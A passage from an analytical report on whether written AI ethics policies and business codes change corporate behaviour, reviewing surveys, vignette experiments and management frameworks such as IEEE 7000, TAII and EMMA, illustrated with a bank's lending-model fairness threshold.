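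The IBM and Finnish findings conflict less than they seem to. The Finnish executives doubted that customers would pay for ethics, but the executives in the IBM study most often cited benefits that customers don't pay for directly: increased trust (61%), a stronger reputation (57%) and lower reputational risk (54%). At one financial services firm, a team reviewed all 165 inputs to a credit scoring model and removed three that had no causal link to a person's ability to repay. The leader responsible for AI governance there justified such work largely as a way to reduce risk to the firm's reputation.

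The questions differed too. IBM asked executives which business benefits they had realized from investing in AI ethics, and so seems to have assumed that there were some. Yet 62% also reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, which the Finnish executives would probably have recognized.

### How many companies have written AI policies

Estimates of how common AI policies are vary a good deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organizations without any responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. These figures are not fully independent, because they come from a joint survey with McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organizations took part, and the respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise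 in it.

ISACA (2026), an association for specialists in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 of these specialists and found much lower numbers. The table compares its results with those from IBM and from Baldwin's managers.

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 11% have no responsible AI policies |
| ISACA | 38% have a formal, comprehensive AI policy (28% in 2025), 30% a limited one and 25% none |
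| IBM Institute for Business Value | 43% have stated AI ethics principles and 33% have governance policies that address AI ethics, at least in part |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 60% of managers report AI ethics guidelines |

Some of the variation probably comes from who answered the surveys. An organization with someone in charge of AI governance is more likely to have a policy, and that person is more likely to know about it. The surveys also counted different things. An "AI policy" may be just a ban on pasting customer data into a chatbot, with nothing about bias or explanations. Judging by IBM's figures, more companies have stated principles than have policies for carrying them out. But the share with some kind of written policy is clearly rising, so the companies in Baker-Brunnbauer's study, most of which had no AI guideline, are no longer typical.

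AI policies for board directors are rarer. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% of whom had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months. 54% said their company had no guidance for directors' use of it, and only 6% reported a formal policy for the board. These companies may still have detailed AI rules for their products and staff.

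There is much less evidence on how well leaders know their companies' policies. Kiteworks' *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and Policy Controls* cites the ISACA poll, in which only 38% of practitioners were confident that their board understood AI risk. That figure reflects an outside view of the board, and it concerns understanding of risk rather than knowledge of policy. In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, while 14% named a lack of executive support. None of these surveys included the simple test of asking leaders to describe what their own policy requires.

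A company may also have a policy that its staff can't carry out. A survey of 300 senior leaders at Fortune 500 companies by the firm Sedgwick found that formal oversight had moved ahead of the processes, controls, tools and skills needed in daily work (described in Fortune, 2025).

The same caution applies to what companies say their policies achieve, since these are also opinions about effectiveness, like those of the managers in 1999. In the Stanford HAI figures, 25% of organizations credited responsible AI policies with reducing the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But in both years, only 8% reported having had any AI incident. Some respondents may have been thinking of older incidents, or of ones they believed a policy had prevented.

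McKinsey also reports that organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored as high as 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without one. This seems to support giving each requirement an owner, but governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so having an owner may raise the score by definition. Only 5% of the organizations, about 25 of 500, had no function with primary responsibility for AI governance.

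### Which principles executives use

None of these surveys asks executives directly which principles they use when they decide about AI. The closest question, in the survey by Stanford and McKinsey, is which regulations and frameworks influence an organization's decisions on responsible AI. The GDPR came first with 60%, followed by the EU AI Act with 43%. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, had 36%, and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had 33%. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had only 16%, down from 21% a year earlier.

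This order is consistent with the Finnish interviews, in which the GDPR was the only set of rules with a clear place in managers' work. It also suggests published principles have less influence than laws and technical standards. But the named options did not include a business code or company values, so executives who relied on general business ethics had no obvious way to say so. The question was also about influences on the organization, not the executive's own reasons.

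Smith and colleagues asked participants an open question about how an organization's AI principles or policy influenced their use of generative AI, but published no tally of the answers. Baldwin and colleagues asked which AI ethics principles people considered, but not whether they had learned them from an AI guideline or from ordinary business life.

A better survey would ask executives to make a decision before showing them any list of principles. It could describe the bank's lending model, with its approval rates of 58% and 42%, and ask what they would do and why. Researchers could then count how many mentioned the law, a business code, an AI guideline, the bank's reputation or simply what seemed fair. The answers would still be about an imaginary bank, but executives could give business ethics as a reason.

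## Experiments on whether written rules change conduct

The best way to test whether written rules change conduct is to assign them at random. For the bank's lending model, a researcher could ask many teams to build a model from the same data. The researcher would tell all of them that the bank values treating customers fairly, and would also give a randomly chosen half a written requirement with a measure, a threshold and an owner. Suppose 40% of teams without the requirement would compare approval rates between groups of applicants, and 60% of teams with it would. The researcher would need nearly 100 teams in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and few banks could provide that many.

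Most published experiments concern ordinary workplace ethics, such as gifts and kickbacks, and they usually record what people say they or someone else would do.

### A gift from a supplier

Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees’ Unethical Decisions*, asked people to imagine Alex, a newly hired technology manager who has to choose an information system provider from three companies offering very similar prices. A few days before the decision, one of the companies sends Alex an iPhone.

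The researchers varied three parts of the story:

- The company's code told employees either to return all gifts and report them, or only to be responsible and keep up good relationships with colleagues and business partners.
- Breaking the rules could lead either to dismissal or legal action, or to a verbal warning and training.
- Alex had noticed over 90 days either that all the other managers kept gifts or that none did.

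Koetz and Hudson began with an exploratory study of 275 people recruited through MTurk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one version of the story and explained what Alex would do, what they would do themselves, and why. In one version, the code banned gifts, the punishment was severe and the other managers kept gifts anyway. Participants who read it cited the other managers' behavior 22 times as a reason for Alex to keep the phone, but only three times as a reason to keep it themselves. Koetz and Hudson think people underestimate how much others influence them, though participants may also have wanted to look good.

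Some participants decided that a code nobody followed was "purely for show". Others assumed the company banned gifts even though the code they had read did not mention them. People seem to learn a rule about gifts from ordinary life, which makes a vague code work better than it otherwise would. This does not help with a requirement that each group's approval rate be at least 80% of the highest group's, because nobody learns that rule from ordinary life.

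In the main experiment, 374 managers in the United States each read one randomly chosen version. They rated how likely Alex was to keep the phone, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The table shows the average ratings.

| Code | Punishment | Other managers refuse gifts | Other managers keep gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General values only | Weak | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| General values only | Strong | 1.75 | 5.59 |
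| Clear ban on gifts | Weak | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Clear ban on gifts | Strong | 1.93 | 4.27 |

The other managers' behavior mattered most. Across the four rows, the average rating was 1.93 when those managers refused gifts and 5.01 when they kept them. The published test statistics imply that the managers' behavior accounted for a little over half of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while the clarity of the code accounted for about 2%. Punishment had no significant effect on its own.

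When the other managers kept gifts, a clear ban helped only when combined with strong punishment. Together they lowered the rating from 5.18 to 4.27. With weak punishment, the clear ban lowered it only to 5.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even 4.27 is above the middle of the scale, so participants still thought Alex slightly more likely to keep the phone than to return it. When the other managers refused gifts, the rules made little difference, but the ratings were already so low that they had little room to fall.

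Koetz and Hudson also conclude that strong punishment can backfire when the rules are vague, because employees may see the threat as empty, or resent it and do the opposite. The evidence for this is weak. Among managers who kept gifts, strong punishment raised the rating from 5.18 to 5.59 under the vague code, but the margins of error overlap.

The researchers based their conclusion on a different comparison. Under the vague code, the gap between honest and dishonest workplaces was 0.88 points wider with strong punishment than with weak. Slightly more than half of that difference comes from the honest workplaces, where the rating was lower with strong punishment (1.75) than with weak (2.22). A lower rating means people were more honest, so this part of the difference is not evidence that punishment backfired.

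The comparison between colleagues and codes is also somewhat uneven. The other managers in the story were unanimous, and participants noticed. Their ratings of how unethical those managers were differed by 2.7 points between the versions. Ratings of how clear and strict the code was differed by only 0.5 points, so many participants had apparently not taken in what it said. A code that people had absorbed might have had more effect, although real employees also skim codes.

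The vague code that Koetz and Hudson call "implicit" was a written document, so their experiment compares specific text with general text, much as the bank might compare its fairness threshold with "Treat customers fairly". The experiment supports specific requirements backed by consequences, but doesn't show what happens when a company has nothing in writing.

### A code for software developers

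McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, came closer to comparing explicit with implicit ethics. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half were told only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and were shown a short version of the code, with the option to open the full text.

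Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma. The researchers based most of these on questions programmers had posted in an online forum about subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. One vignette was about whether to copy the company's code onto a personal drive to work on it at home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within the limits only when it detected an inspection. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

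The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among either students or professionals. For example, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have copied the files, as would 6 of the 56 who did not. McNamara and colleagues used website data to check whether the students had looked at the material. Excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

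However, the study could have missed a fairly large effect. With groups of 49 and 56, the shares choosing an action would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be significant, and by more after correcting for multiple tests. In the vignette on user data, 31% of professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 39% of those who did not see it. Among students, the shares were 28% and 44%. These gaps could reflect the code or chance, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

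The code also had little chance to affect participants' decisions. They read it once, for an invented employer, without any training or a boss who might ask about it later. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, consider it "rather simplistic" to test people's decisions immediately after they read a code. Of the 105 professionals, 39 already knew that the ACM had a code, so some people in the comparison group may have known what it required. Still, if a company introduces its AI principles with one email and a web page, its employees get about as much exposure as these participants did.

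The experiment followed the design of one that Cleek and Leonard published in 1998, which used business students and also found no significant effect. The two results support each other, but both are limited because participants read the code only once.

A news story may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after finishing the vignettes. None of them would have written the software to evade tests, while the other students were significantly more willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and well-known scandals. The Dutch executives who remembered the benefits scandal would probably agree. But knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may have been more cautious anyway.

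### Telling managers about AI law

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, ran an experiment on managers' views of AI itself. The same team had described it in an earlier working paper, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, retail and transportation. Each manager first read a short text about AI in business. About a fifth of them, the control group, read that managers need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The others read about one of four kinds of law instead:

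- the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the approach of the federal agency that oversees their industry
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's data privacy law

The control text was a good choice because it also discussed ethical concerns, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from the information about law than from the mention of ethics.

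All four legal texts made managers rate AI safety as more important. The texts on existing law and on privacy law also increased concern about privacy, and the text on agencies increased concern about bias and transparency. None clearly increased concern about layoffs. The researchers' summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* (Brookings), notes that not all of the increases were statistically significant.

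The legal texts also made managers more reluctant to use AI. On average, managers planned to use it in 3.4 business processes in the following year, and reading about the Algorithmic Accountability Act lowered that number by 0.55, or about 16%. It also raised the share of the AI budget that managers would spend on strategy by three percentage points, from an average of about 15%, mostly by reducing the shares for training employees and buying software.

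It is hard to say whether these changes would have made AI more ethical. The count falls by one whether a manager gives up a risky hiring tool or a harmless sales forecast. Cuéllar and colleagues describe the strategy spending as including ethical issues, but the survey item asked about strategy "compatible with the company's overall business strategy" and did not mention ethics.

Managers who read about existing law cut their plans at least as much as those who read about the proposed act, even though existing law already applied to all of them. This suggests that managers can overlook a rule that is already in force, so reminding them of it when they make a decision may do more good than writing another one.

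The effect of agency rules is harder to interpret because the texts differed by industry, and an average across them mixes stricter rules with looser ones. Health care managers read that a regulator would examine AI products before companies could sell them, while transportation managers read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers.

The Brookings summary suggests that managers are more likely to respond to concrete guidelines, especially ones with measurable results. The researchers consider safety easier to measure than bias, and inferred this from managers' stronger response on safety. The inference would support the bank's numerical threshold, but the experiment did not compare concrete guidelines with vague ones. Most of the texts also described laws that could bring lawsuits or official scrutiny, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a written rule from that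 of possible enforcement.

When Lee and colleagues asked managers who was primarily responsible for ethical issues with AI at their company, 39% chose managers, 21% the suppliers of AI software and 17% engineers. Reading the legal texts made managers more concerned but generally did not change these answers.

### Studies of business codes

Research on business codes covers many more companies and employees than these three experiments. In their 2008 review, Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether codes work.

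| Result | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| Codes are counterproductive | One study |

About half of the studies found at least a weak benefit. But this count gives a small classroom study the same weight as one with 10,000 questionnaires, and it treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence of no relationship. Most of the studies (61%) measured people's perceptions, and questionnaires tended to give more favorable results than other methods. Only four studies used more or less objective data, such as civil actions against companies, and only five were laboratory experiments.

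The experiments in the review suggest that support from top management and sanctions matter. Hegarty and Sims (1979) had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks. Students who first read a letter from the company president supporting ethical behavior made more ethical decisions than students whose letter did not mention it. The letter was both a written statement and a sign of what the president wanted, so its effect combines explicit and implicit ethics. Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) found that codes influenced students only when backed by sanctions. Koetz and Hudson's result for dishonest workplaces is similar, which makes it more credible.

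In an experiment by Ford and colleagues (1982), participants imagined that their boss had made a calculation error that made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss wanted them to sign the false report and destroy the real figures. Some participants learned that the business code offered amnesty to employees who told the boss's superior the truth, while others learned that it did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment shows only that the boss had more influence than the code.

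Evidence from actual conduct is scarcer. Kaptein and Wempe studied Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport before and after it introduced a code. Six months later, damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25%. Vehicle damage is a better measure than opinions about ethics, but the study didn't compare Schiphol with a similar airport that had no new code. Drivers may also have been more careful for a while because management was paying attention.

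Mathews (1987) compared the codes of 485 American manufacturers with the civil actions federal agencies had brought against them, and found a slight effect that was not significant. Companies often write a code because they are already in legal trouble, so a useful code could appear to do nothing when companies with and without codes are compared. To deal with this, Kaptein and Schwartz recommend following several companies from before they introduce a code until well afterward.

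*An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics* (Babri, Davidson and Helin, 2019) reviewed 100 studies from mid-2005 to mid-2016. Nearly half examined the content of codes, and about 35 examined their effects. Most of those 35 found "somewhat positive effects", a slightly better result than in an earlier review, but the researchers warn against generalizing because the studies measured such different things. About a third of the 35 concerned supply chains, often working conditions in Asian factories, and the researchers conclude that codes alone do not adequately protect workers' rights.

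Babri and colleagues left out experiments on undergraduates because students lack professional experience. Their review is therefore more relevant to working managers, but it omits some of the studies best able to isolate the effect of a code. The two reviews selected their studies differently, so comparing them can't show whether codes became more effective over time.

Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, found that having a code explains very little of the unethical behavior that people observe. A statistical model that also included the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and support from senior and local managers explained 32%. A company that only writes a code can therefore expect little from it. Kaptein also found that codes can do harm in some circumstances.

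### From gifts to lending models

Alex knows that the phone is there and that keeping it is a choice, but an executive making decisions about AI may not know that a lending model approves far fewer people in one group. A ban on gifts works mainly by discouraging people from doing something they already recognize, while a requirement to test a model makes somebody look for a problem. Experiments about temptation hardly address this second use of written rules, so their results may understate how much written requirements can help with AI, especially with accidental failures.

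The strong influence of colleagues may not carry over fully either. Alex had 90 days to see what other managers did with gifts. Few executives watch other teams test models for bias, so good habits may spread more slowly. Bad habits could still spread, because anyone can see another team win praise for releasing its product early.

Stated intentions are probably least reliable when following a rule means giving something up, as Alex would have to give up the phone. Meeting the bank's threshold could mean accepting dozens of bad loans or refusing dozens of good borrowers, and an executive who supports the threshold in a survey may change their mind after seeing how much money the bank would lose. Surveys could also err in the other direction. A manager who says that a new law would make her drop an AI project may keep it once lawyers explain what the law requires.

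Executives also write the rules and set the example for others, so they resemble the president who wrote to Hegarty and Sims's students, or the boss with the false report, more than they resemble Alex. The experiments on gifts and vignettes are therefore better evidence about the employees who have to follow an AI requirement than about the executives who decide whether to have one. The survey on AI law is more relevant to executives, but it tested the prospect of outside regulation, not a company's own principles.

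The need for consequences is probably the finding that best applies to AI, because an unenforced AI requirement can look as empty as an unenforced ban on gifts. The bank could enforce a requirement by refusing to release a lending model until someone outside the team had checked its results. This would avoid punishment, which Kelley's interviewees thought unsuitable for accidental breaches, but these experiments did not test such a check.

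## Management frameworks proposed by researchers

Researchers have proposed several management frameworks for organizing work such as having an outsider check a bank's lending model before release. For such a check, the bank has to decide who sets the requirement, who runs the check and who hears about the result. All the frameworks rely on written documents, so they show what explicit representation could look like in a company. They differ mainly in whether the requirements come from the people a system affects, the company's own values or the risks to its business.

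### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, the engineering standard that Agbese and colleagues cited on the duties of top management, is the most detailed of these frameworks. IEEE (2021) launched it in September 2021 after five years of preparation, and ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) published it as an international standard in November 2022. It is the most developed method for turning ethics into AI requirements, but it applies to products and services of all kinds.

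Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how a company uses the IEEE 7000 standard. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair, so they know it well but are not neutral. The company applies the method to one system at a time, starting from an early description of what the system will do. A facilitator called a Value Lead, who needs a good grasp of moral philosophy and system development, guides the project and helps engineers and managers understand each other. The Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics", because managers and developers are all supposed to take part.

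The project team begins by identifying the people the system will affect and studying the place where they will use it. It then elicits values, which means drawing out what matters to those people, by asking three questions from moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism:** Which human, social, economic or other values would the system help or harm if it came into wide use?
- **Virtue ethics:** What would the system do to the character of the people it affects in the long run?
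- **Duty ethics:** Which of the team members' own principles does the system affect, and which of these do they most want to preserve in society?

If the local culture has an ethical tradition that these questions miss, the team adds a fourth question based on that tradition.

Across three case studies, each participant named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna listed 54 ways its platform could violate a value and 63 positive values it could promote. The team sorts such answers into clusters around core values. For a voice assistant, demands for data security and for the company not to sell recordings would both go under privacy. The team then uses the law and the philosophical literature to fill gaps in each cluster, because people's intuitions about privacy, for example, cover much less than the GDPR does.

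Executives and representatives of the affected people rank the clusters by seven criteria. These include whether the system is good for society, whether the company's leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities, and whether the company can commit to them in its business mission. They also include whether the company respects its own stated ethical principles, if it has any, and whether it considers existing ethical guidelines. The process therefore uses both business ethics and AI principles to check values that the team has already collected from other people.

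The team turns the values into "ethical value requirements" for the system. For privacy, one requirement might be that users can easily give informed consent, based on information a layperson can understand. The company can add a threshold, such as nine out of ten test users being able to say what they agreed to. The team then looks for threats, meaning anything that could prevent the system from meeting the requirement, and designs a control for each one. If the threat is that people click past a long notice, the control might be a two-sentence notice shown before any recording starts. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is and records the risk that remains.

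Some requirements call for management action rather than software. Spiekermann and Winkler describe an app that lets older customers in a fashion store summon an assistant. The app is useful only if the store employs enough assistants to respond.

The main document is the Value Register, which links each core value to its requirements, threats and controls in a numbered chain. A manager can use it to check whether anyone has acted on a given value. After release, the company records in the register whether the expected benefits and harms appeared.

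The method also depends on implicit ethics. Spiekermann and Winkler list five conditions that a company must meet:

- readiness to involve a wide group of stakeholders
- an open and inclusive project culture
- a commitment to quality
- a dedication to ethical values at the top
- enough time and resources

The standard's introduction, in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), mentions the same five points but says only that they make the standard easier to apply. On either reading, a company would struggle to make up for a poor culture by adopting IEEE 7000.

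### Starting without a list of principles

Value Leads are supposed to keep published lists of principles away from the team at the start. Spiekermann and Winkler argue that such lists leave out values that matter for a particular product. In 2017, when a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa in the United States replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied, "No one said life is a fun event". The choice between compassion and toughness could affect children who grow up with such a device, but neither value is among the commonly published AI principles.

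They also argue that a list narrows what people notice. Students in Vienna analyzed a system for tracking older customers' locations in a fashion store. Those who had read a list of values that included privacy named privacy as the most important challenge. Another group did not read the list but visited the store and talked to customers, and concluded that the system's main value was helpfulness. However, the groups differed in two ways, so the visit alone could explain the result. A better comparison would have sent both groups to the store and given only one of them the list.

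IEEE 7000 produces a lot of writing but brings in principles late, which fits poorly with the view that companies should begin by writing AI principles down. The principles are still useful at that stage. If the team in the fashion store had ranked helpfulness above privacy, the criterion on existing guidelines, together with privacy law, would require the company to move privacy up, or at least high enough to comply with the law.

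### TAII's twelve steps

Baker-Brunnbauer, whose 2021 interviews are the source of the claim about executives, takes a different starting point. The framework in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, known as TAII, is for companies that want to begin work on AI ethics without much knowledge of philosophy. Baker-Brunnbauer, in *TAII Framework Canvas*, describes its twelve steps:

1. **Company values:** State the values that will shape the business model and the description of the AI system.
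2. **Business model:** Describe how the company creates and captures value.
3. **Brief overview:** Describe the AI system's purpose, use and input data.
4. **Stakeholders:** List the people and organizations involved, inside and outside the company.
5. **Justice:** Consider the regulations and standards that apply, along with transparency and democratic values.
6. **Risk:** Assess possible harm, including unintended results, and the groups it would affect.
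7. **Common good:** Compare the system with the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
8. **Ethics:** Draw up the core list of ethical requirements, based on the seven EU requirements.
9. **Translation:** Apply the principles and requirements to the system and its surroundings.
10. **Merge:** Bring the results together, describe the current state and plan improvements.
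11. **Execution:** Implement the plan, test it and verify the results.
12. **Certification:** Have the system's safety assessed, because the law demands it or to be more transparent.

People from different parts of the company and from outside it work through the steps in workshops and fill in a "canvas", a large chart with a space for each step. The company repeats the steps as the system or the law changes. Polo Friz (2022) writes in *Applying the TAII Framework on Tesla Bot* that the framework also calls for an internal ethics board to supervise the company's AI systems. A company that follows the framework ends up with a short description of the system, a list of requirements and a record of its decisions.

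TAII starts with company values and brings in the AI principles later. This order makes sense because the managers in the 2021 interviews already thought in terms of company values. By doing so, TAII connects company values to AI principles more directly than the other frameworks do.

The order also has a risk, because the bank would describe a business model based on fast automatic decisions before it asked, in the sixth step, whom its lending model might harm. Spiekermann and Winkler saw a similar problem with a telemedicine company that had fixed its business purpose before the ethical analysis began. Its managers were then less willing to change course. A company using TAII can revisit its business model in the next round, but it may already have spent a good deal of money on the old one.

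In the ninth step, translation, the bank would have to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates. The canvas describes that step in a single sentence and gives no method for choosing. TAII therefore reminds managers to make requirements specific but leaves the hardest part to them.

### EMMA

The EMMA framework (short for "ethical management of AI") is the most abstract of these frameworks. For *Ethical Management of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Brendel, Mirbabaie and colleagues searched the research literature in early 2020 and kept 192 of the 552 papers they found. They concluded that nobody had studied how to manage the ethical side of AI, and proposed EMMA as a starting point for such research.

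The framework divides the work among three levels of management. Strategic managers write an ethical code of conduct for the whole organization and decide which kinds of AI influence are acceptable. Tactical managers compare the options for a particular project, including buying a system from another company, and judge whether it is justified. Operational managers develop and run the system within those limits. At each level, managers consider the system's political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal effects.

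Brendel and colleagues explain why employees at the operational level must also be able to report problems upward. Unethical conduct in traditional business is usually deliberate, as when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, but AI can also cause harm that nobody intended. Microsoft did not design its chatbot Tay to be racist, but Twitter users trained it to be racist soon after its release in 2016. Executives cannot forbid every such outcome in advance, so they depend on the employees who first see a problem to report it.

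EMMA's central document is an organization-wide code, which is much closer to a business code than to a set of AI principles. Brendel and colleagues want this general code in writing and evidently see no need for a separate AI code.

To decide which projects need ethical attention, they classify AI systems by how fast they learn on their own and how much they affect people. They describe three sectors: both qualities are low in the first, medium in the second and high in the third. The bank's lending model is hard to place because it greatly affects applicants but may learn nothing new after training. A manager who focused on self-learning could wrongly give it a low priority.

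### The lending model in the ethical requirements stack

Agbese and colleagues propose an ethical requirements stack that gives each level of management its own document. The stack follows Agile portfolio management, which software companies use to connect their strategy with daily development. Agile development proceeds in short rounds so that teams can respond to changes. In the stack, executives choose broad themes, middle managers turn them into large pieces of work called epics, operations managers divide the epics into features, and teams divide the features into small tasks called stories.

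In the stack, the executives' theme is a set of ethical risks to the business. Middle managers interpret it in a management plan, which also allocates people and money and can serve as a road map. Managers at the operations level decide on the smallest set of features worth selling and write reports assessing the ethical risks. Teams keep registers of the risks in their own projects. Updates then pass up from the registers to the reports, and from the reports to the plan.

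Agbese and colleagues do not include a worked example. The table shows what the bank might write about its lending model, which approves 58% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B.

| Layer | Document | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Risk theme | Our loan decisions may treat some groups of applicants unfairly, which could lead to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. |
| Middle managers | Management plan | Every group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The head of consumer lending answers for this each quarter. The team gets one more analyst and has eight weeks. |
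| Operations | Assessment report | Group B's approval rate is 0.72 of group A's, so the model fails and we will not release it. With group A unchanged, group B would need 44 more approvals per 1,000 applications. |
| Teams | Risk register | Lower approval rate in group B, found in a test on 1,000 applications from each group. Possible cause: past refusals in the training data. Owner: lead data scientist. Next step: review borderline cases. Status: open. |

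Suppose that after eight weeks the team has raised group B's approval rate to 45%. The ratio is now 0.78, which still fails, so the team keeps the entry open and the operations manager reports the new figure. The middle manager then has to extend the deadline, find more money or ask the executives whether the bank should accept more bad loans. The executives may dislike being asked, but they can't later claim they weren't told about the problem.

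The table also shows the stack's main weakness. The outcome depends mostly on the 80% threshold, but nothing in the stack leads the middle manager to choose it. Agbese and colleagues acknowledge that the stack does not emphasize how managers should identify ethical requirements, which they call a critical step in management.

If the plan had required equal error rates, which the model already has, operations would have reported success, the team would have closed its entry, and the executives would have read that the risk was under control. Group B's approval rate would have stayed at 42% even though all four of the bank's documents were in order.

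A company could reduce this problem by using the first half of IEEE 7000 before it fills in the stack. Applicants from both groups could explain what they consider fair, and the executives would have to rank the answers openly. The executives might still choose error rates, but they would do so knowingly.

### User stories for autonomous ships

Some of the researchers behind the stack later worked on the missing step by joining 12 Finnish software executives on an autonomous marine transport project. The project aimed to reduce emissions and improve passenger experience and cargo handling. It was still at the concept stage, when IEEE 7000 is most useful.

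The executives learned about IEEE 7000 and ECCOLA, a deck of 21 cards that helps software developers discuss AI ethics. A typical card explains why a subject such as traceability matters, recommends actions and gives a practical example. The executives picked 11 cards that seemed relevant to their businesses. They and the researchers then wrote 253 ethical user stories in eight workshops of one to three hours each.

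A user story describes in one sentence what somebody needs from a system, using the fixed form "As a [role], I want [goal] so that [reason]." In one story from the workshops, a company's data protection manager wants to authenticate the data the system collects, to make sure it is valid. For the bank, a story might read, "As a loan applicant, I want to know the main reason for a refusal so that I can correct a mistake." The format is useful because the writer has to name a person and a reason, which a principle such as transparency does not require.

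The executives then sorted the stories with a common project management method:

- **Must have:** The project is incomplete without it.
- **Should have:** It is valuable, but the project can succeed without it.
- **Could have:** It is welcome if time and money allow.
- **Won't have:** It is irrelevant or not feasible, at least for now.

Nine of the 12 partners took part in the ranking, and the other three were unavailable. They ranked 177 stories and left 76 (30%) unranked. The researchers derived seven requirements from the ranking. The table groups the original eleven cards under the EU requirements they fit best.

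| EU requirement | Cards first chosen | Cards that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explainability, communication, traceability | Communication, traceability |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data, data quality, access to data | All three |
| Technical robustness and safety | System security, system safety | System security |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Accessibility | Accessibility |
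| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental impact | None |
| Accountability | Auditability | None |
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |

System safety was dropped, surprisingly for a project about self-steering ships, and so was environmental impact, even though one of the project's aims was to cut emissions. Explainability and auditability were also dropped, which would make it harder for an outsider to investigate an accident. The eleven cards did not include human oversight.

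The researchers discuss the seven remaining requirements but do not explain why the other four are absent. The executives may have assumed that maritime rules already covered safety, or the missing partners may have cared more about it. The result doesn't prove that the executives considered safety unimportant, but it shows that a careful, well-documented process can omit something obvious.

All three data cards were retained, which is consistent with the importance of privacy in the earlier Finnish interviews. However, these executives spent many hours turning AI principles into specific demands. Executives can evidently work with AI principles when given the cards, even if they would not have looked for the cards themselves.

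The cards probably also limited what the executives thought of. ECCOLA draws on the EU guidelines and earlier IEEE guidance, so it is the kind of list that Value Leads are supposed to keep out of the first discussions. The writers of the stories were mostly executives, and the four stories that the researchers quote take the viewpoints of a chief executive, a data protection manager, a system administrator and a project stakeholder. None takes the viewpoint of a passenger, a sailor or someone who lives near the harbor.

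Fairness is one subject that can get lost in this way. The researchers discuss biased algorithms and diverse development teams under fairness, but the executives had chosen a card about accessibility. A bank that copied the seven requirements would have none that covers the gap in its approval rates. The researchers do say that the list is for reference and that other organizations will have different priorities.

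The researchers put the seven requirements into the ethical requirements canvas, a one-page chart for making a business case. Managers use its nine sections to note the requirements, the people affected, the necessary operations and resources, the effects inside and outside the company, and the costs and benefits. The cost section covers both meeting the requirements and ignoring them. The researchers warn that the canvas could oversimplify ethical dilemmas and encourage companies to do only what the law demands.

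### Harm that costs the company nothing

Both the stack and the canvas present ethics to executives in business terms. This has practical advantages, since companies already have risk committees and budgets for them, and the executives whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed tended to agree that risk is important. Agbese and colleagues also compare risk to the principle of preventing harm. But a company can harm other people without suffering a loss itself.

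The lending example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank $2,000, a good loan earns it $300, and the bank sees a 1% chance of a $5 million penalty if it leaves the gap in approval rates. The expected penalty is $50,000. The bank could meet its 80% threshold in either of two ways, choosing the applicants at random:

- **Approve 44 more people in group B**, at a net cost of about $81,000 (41 bad loans and 3 good ones).
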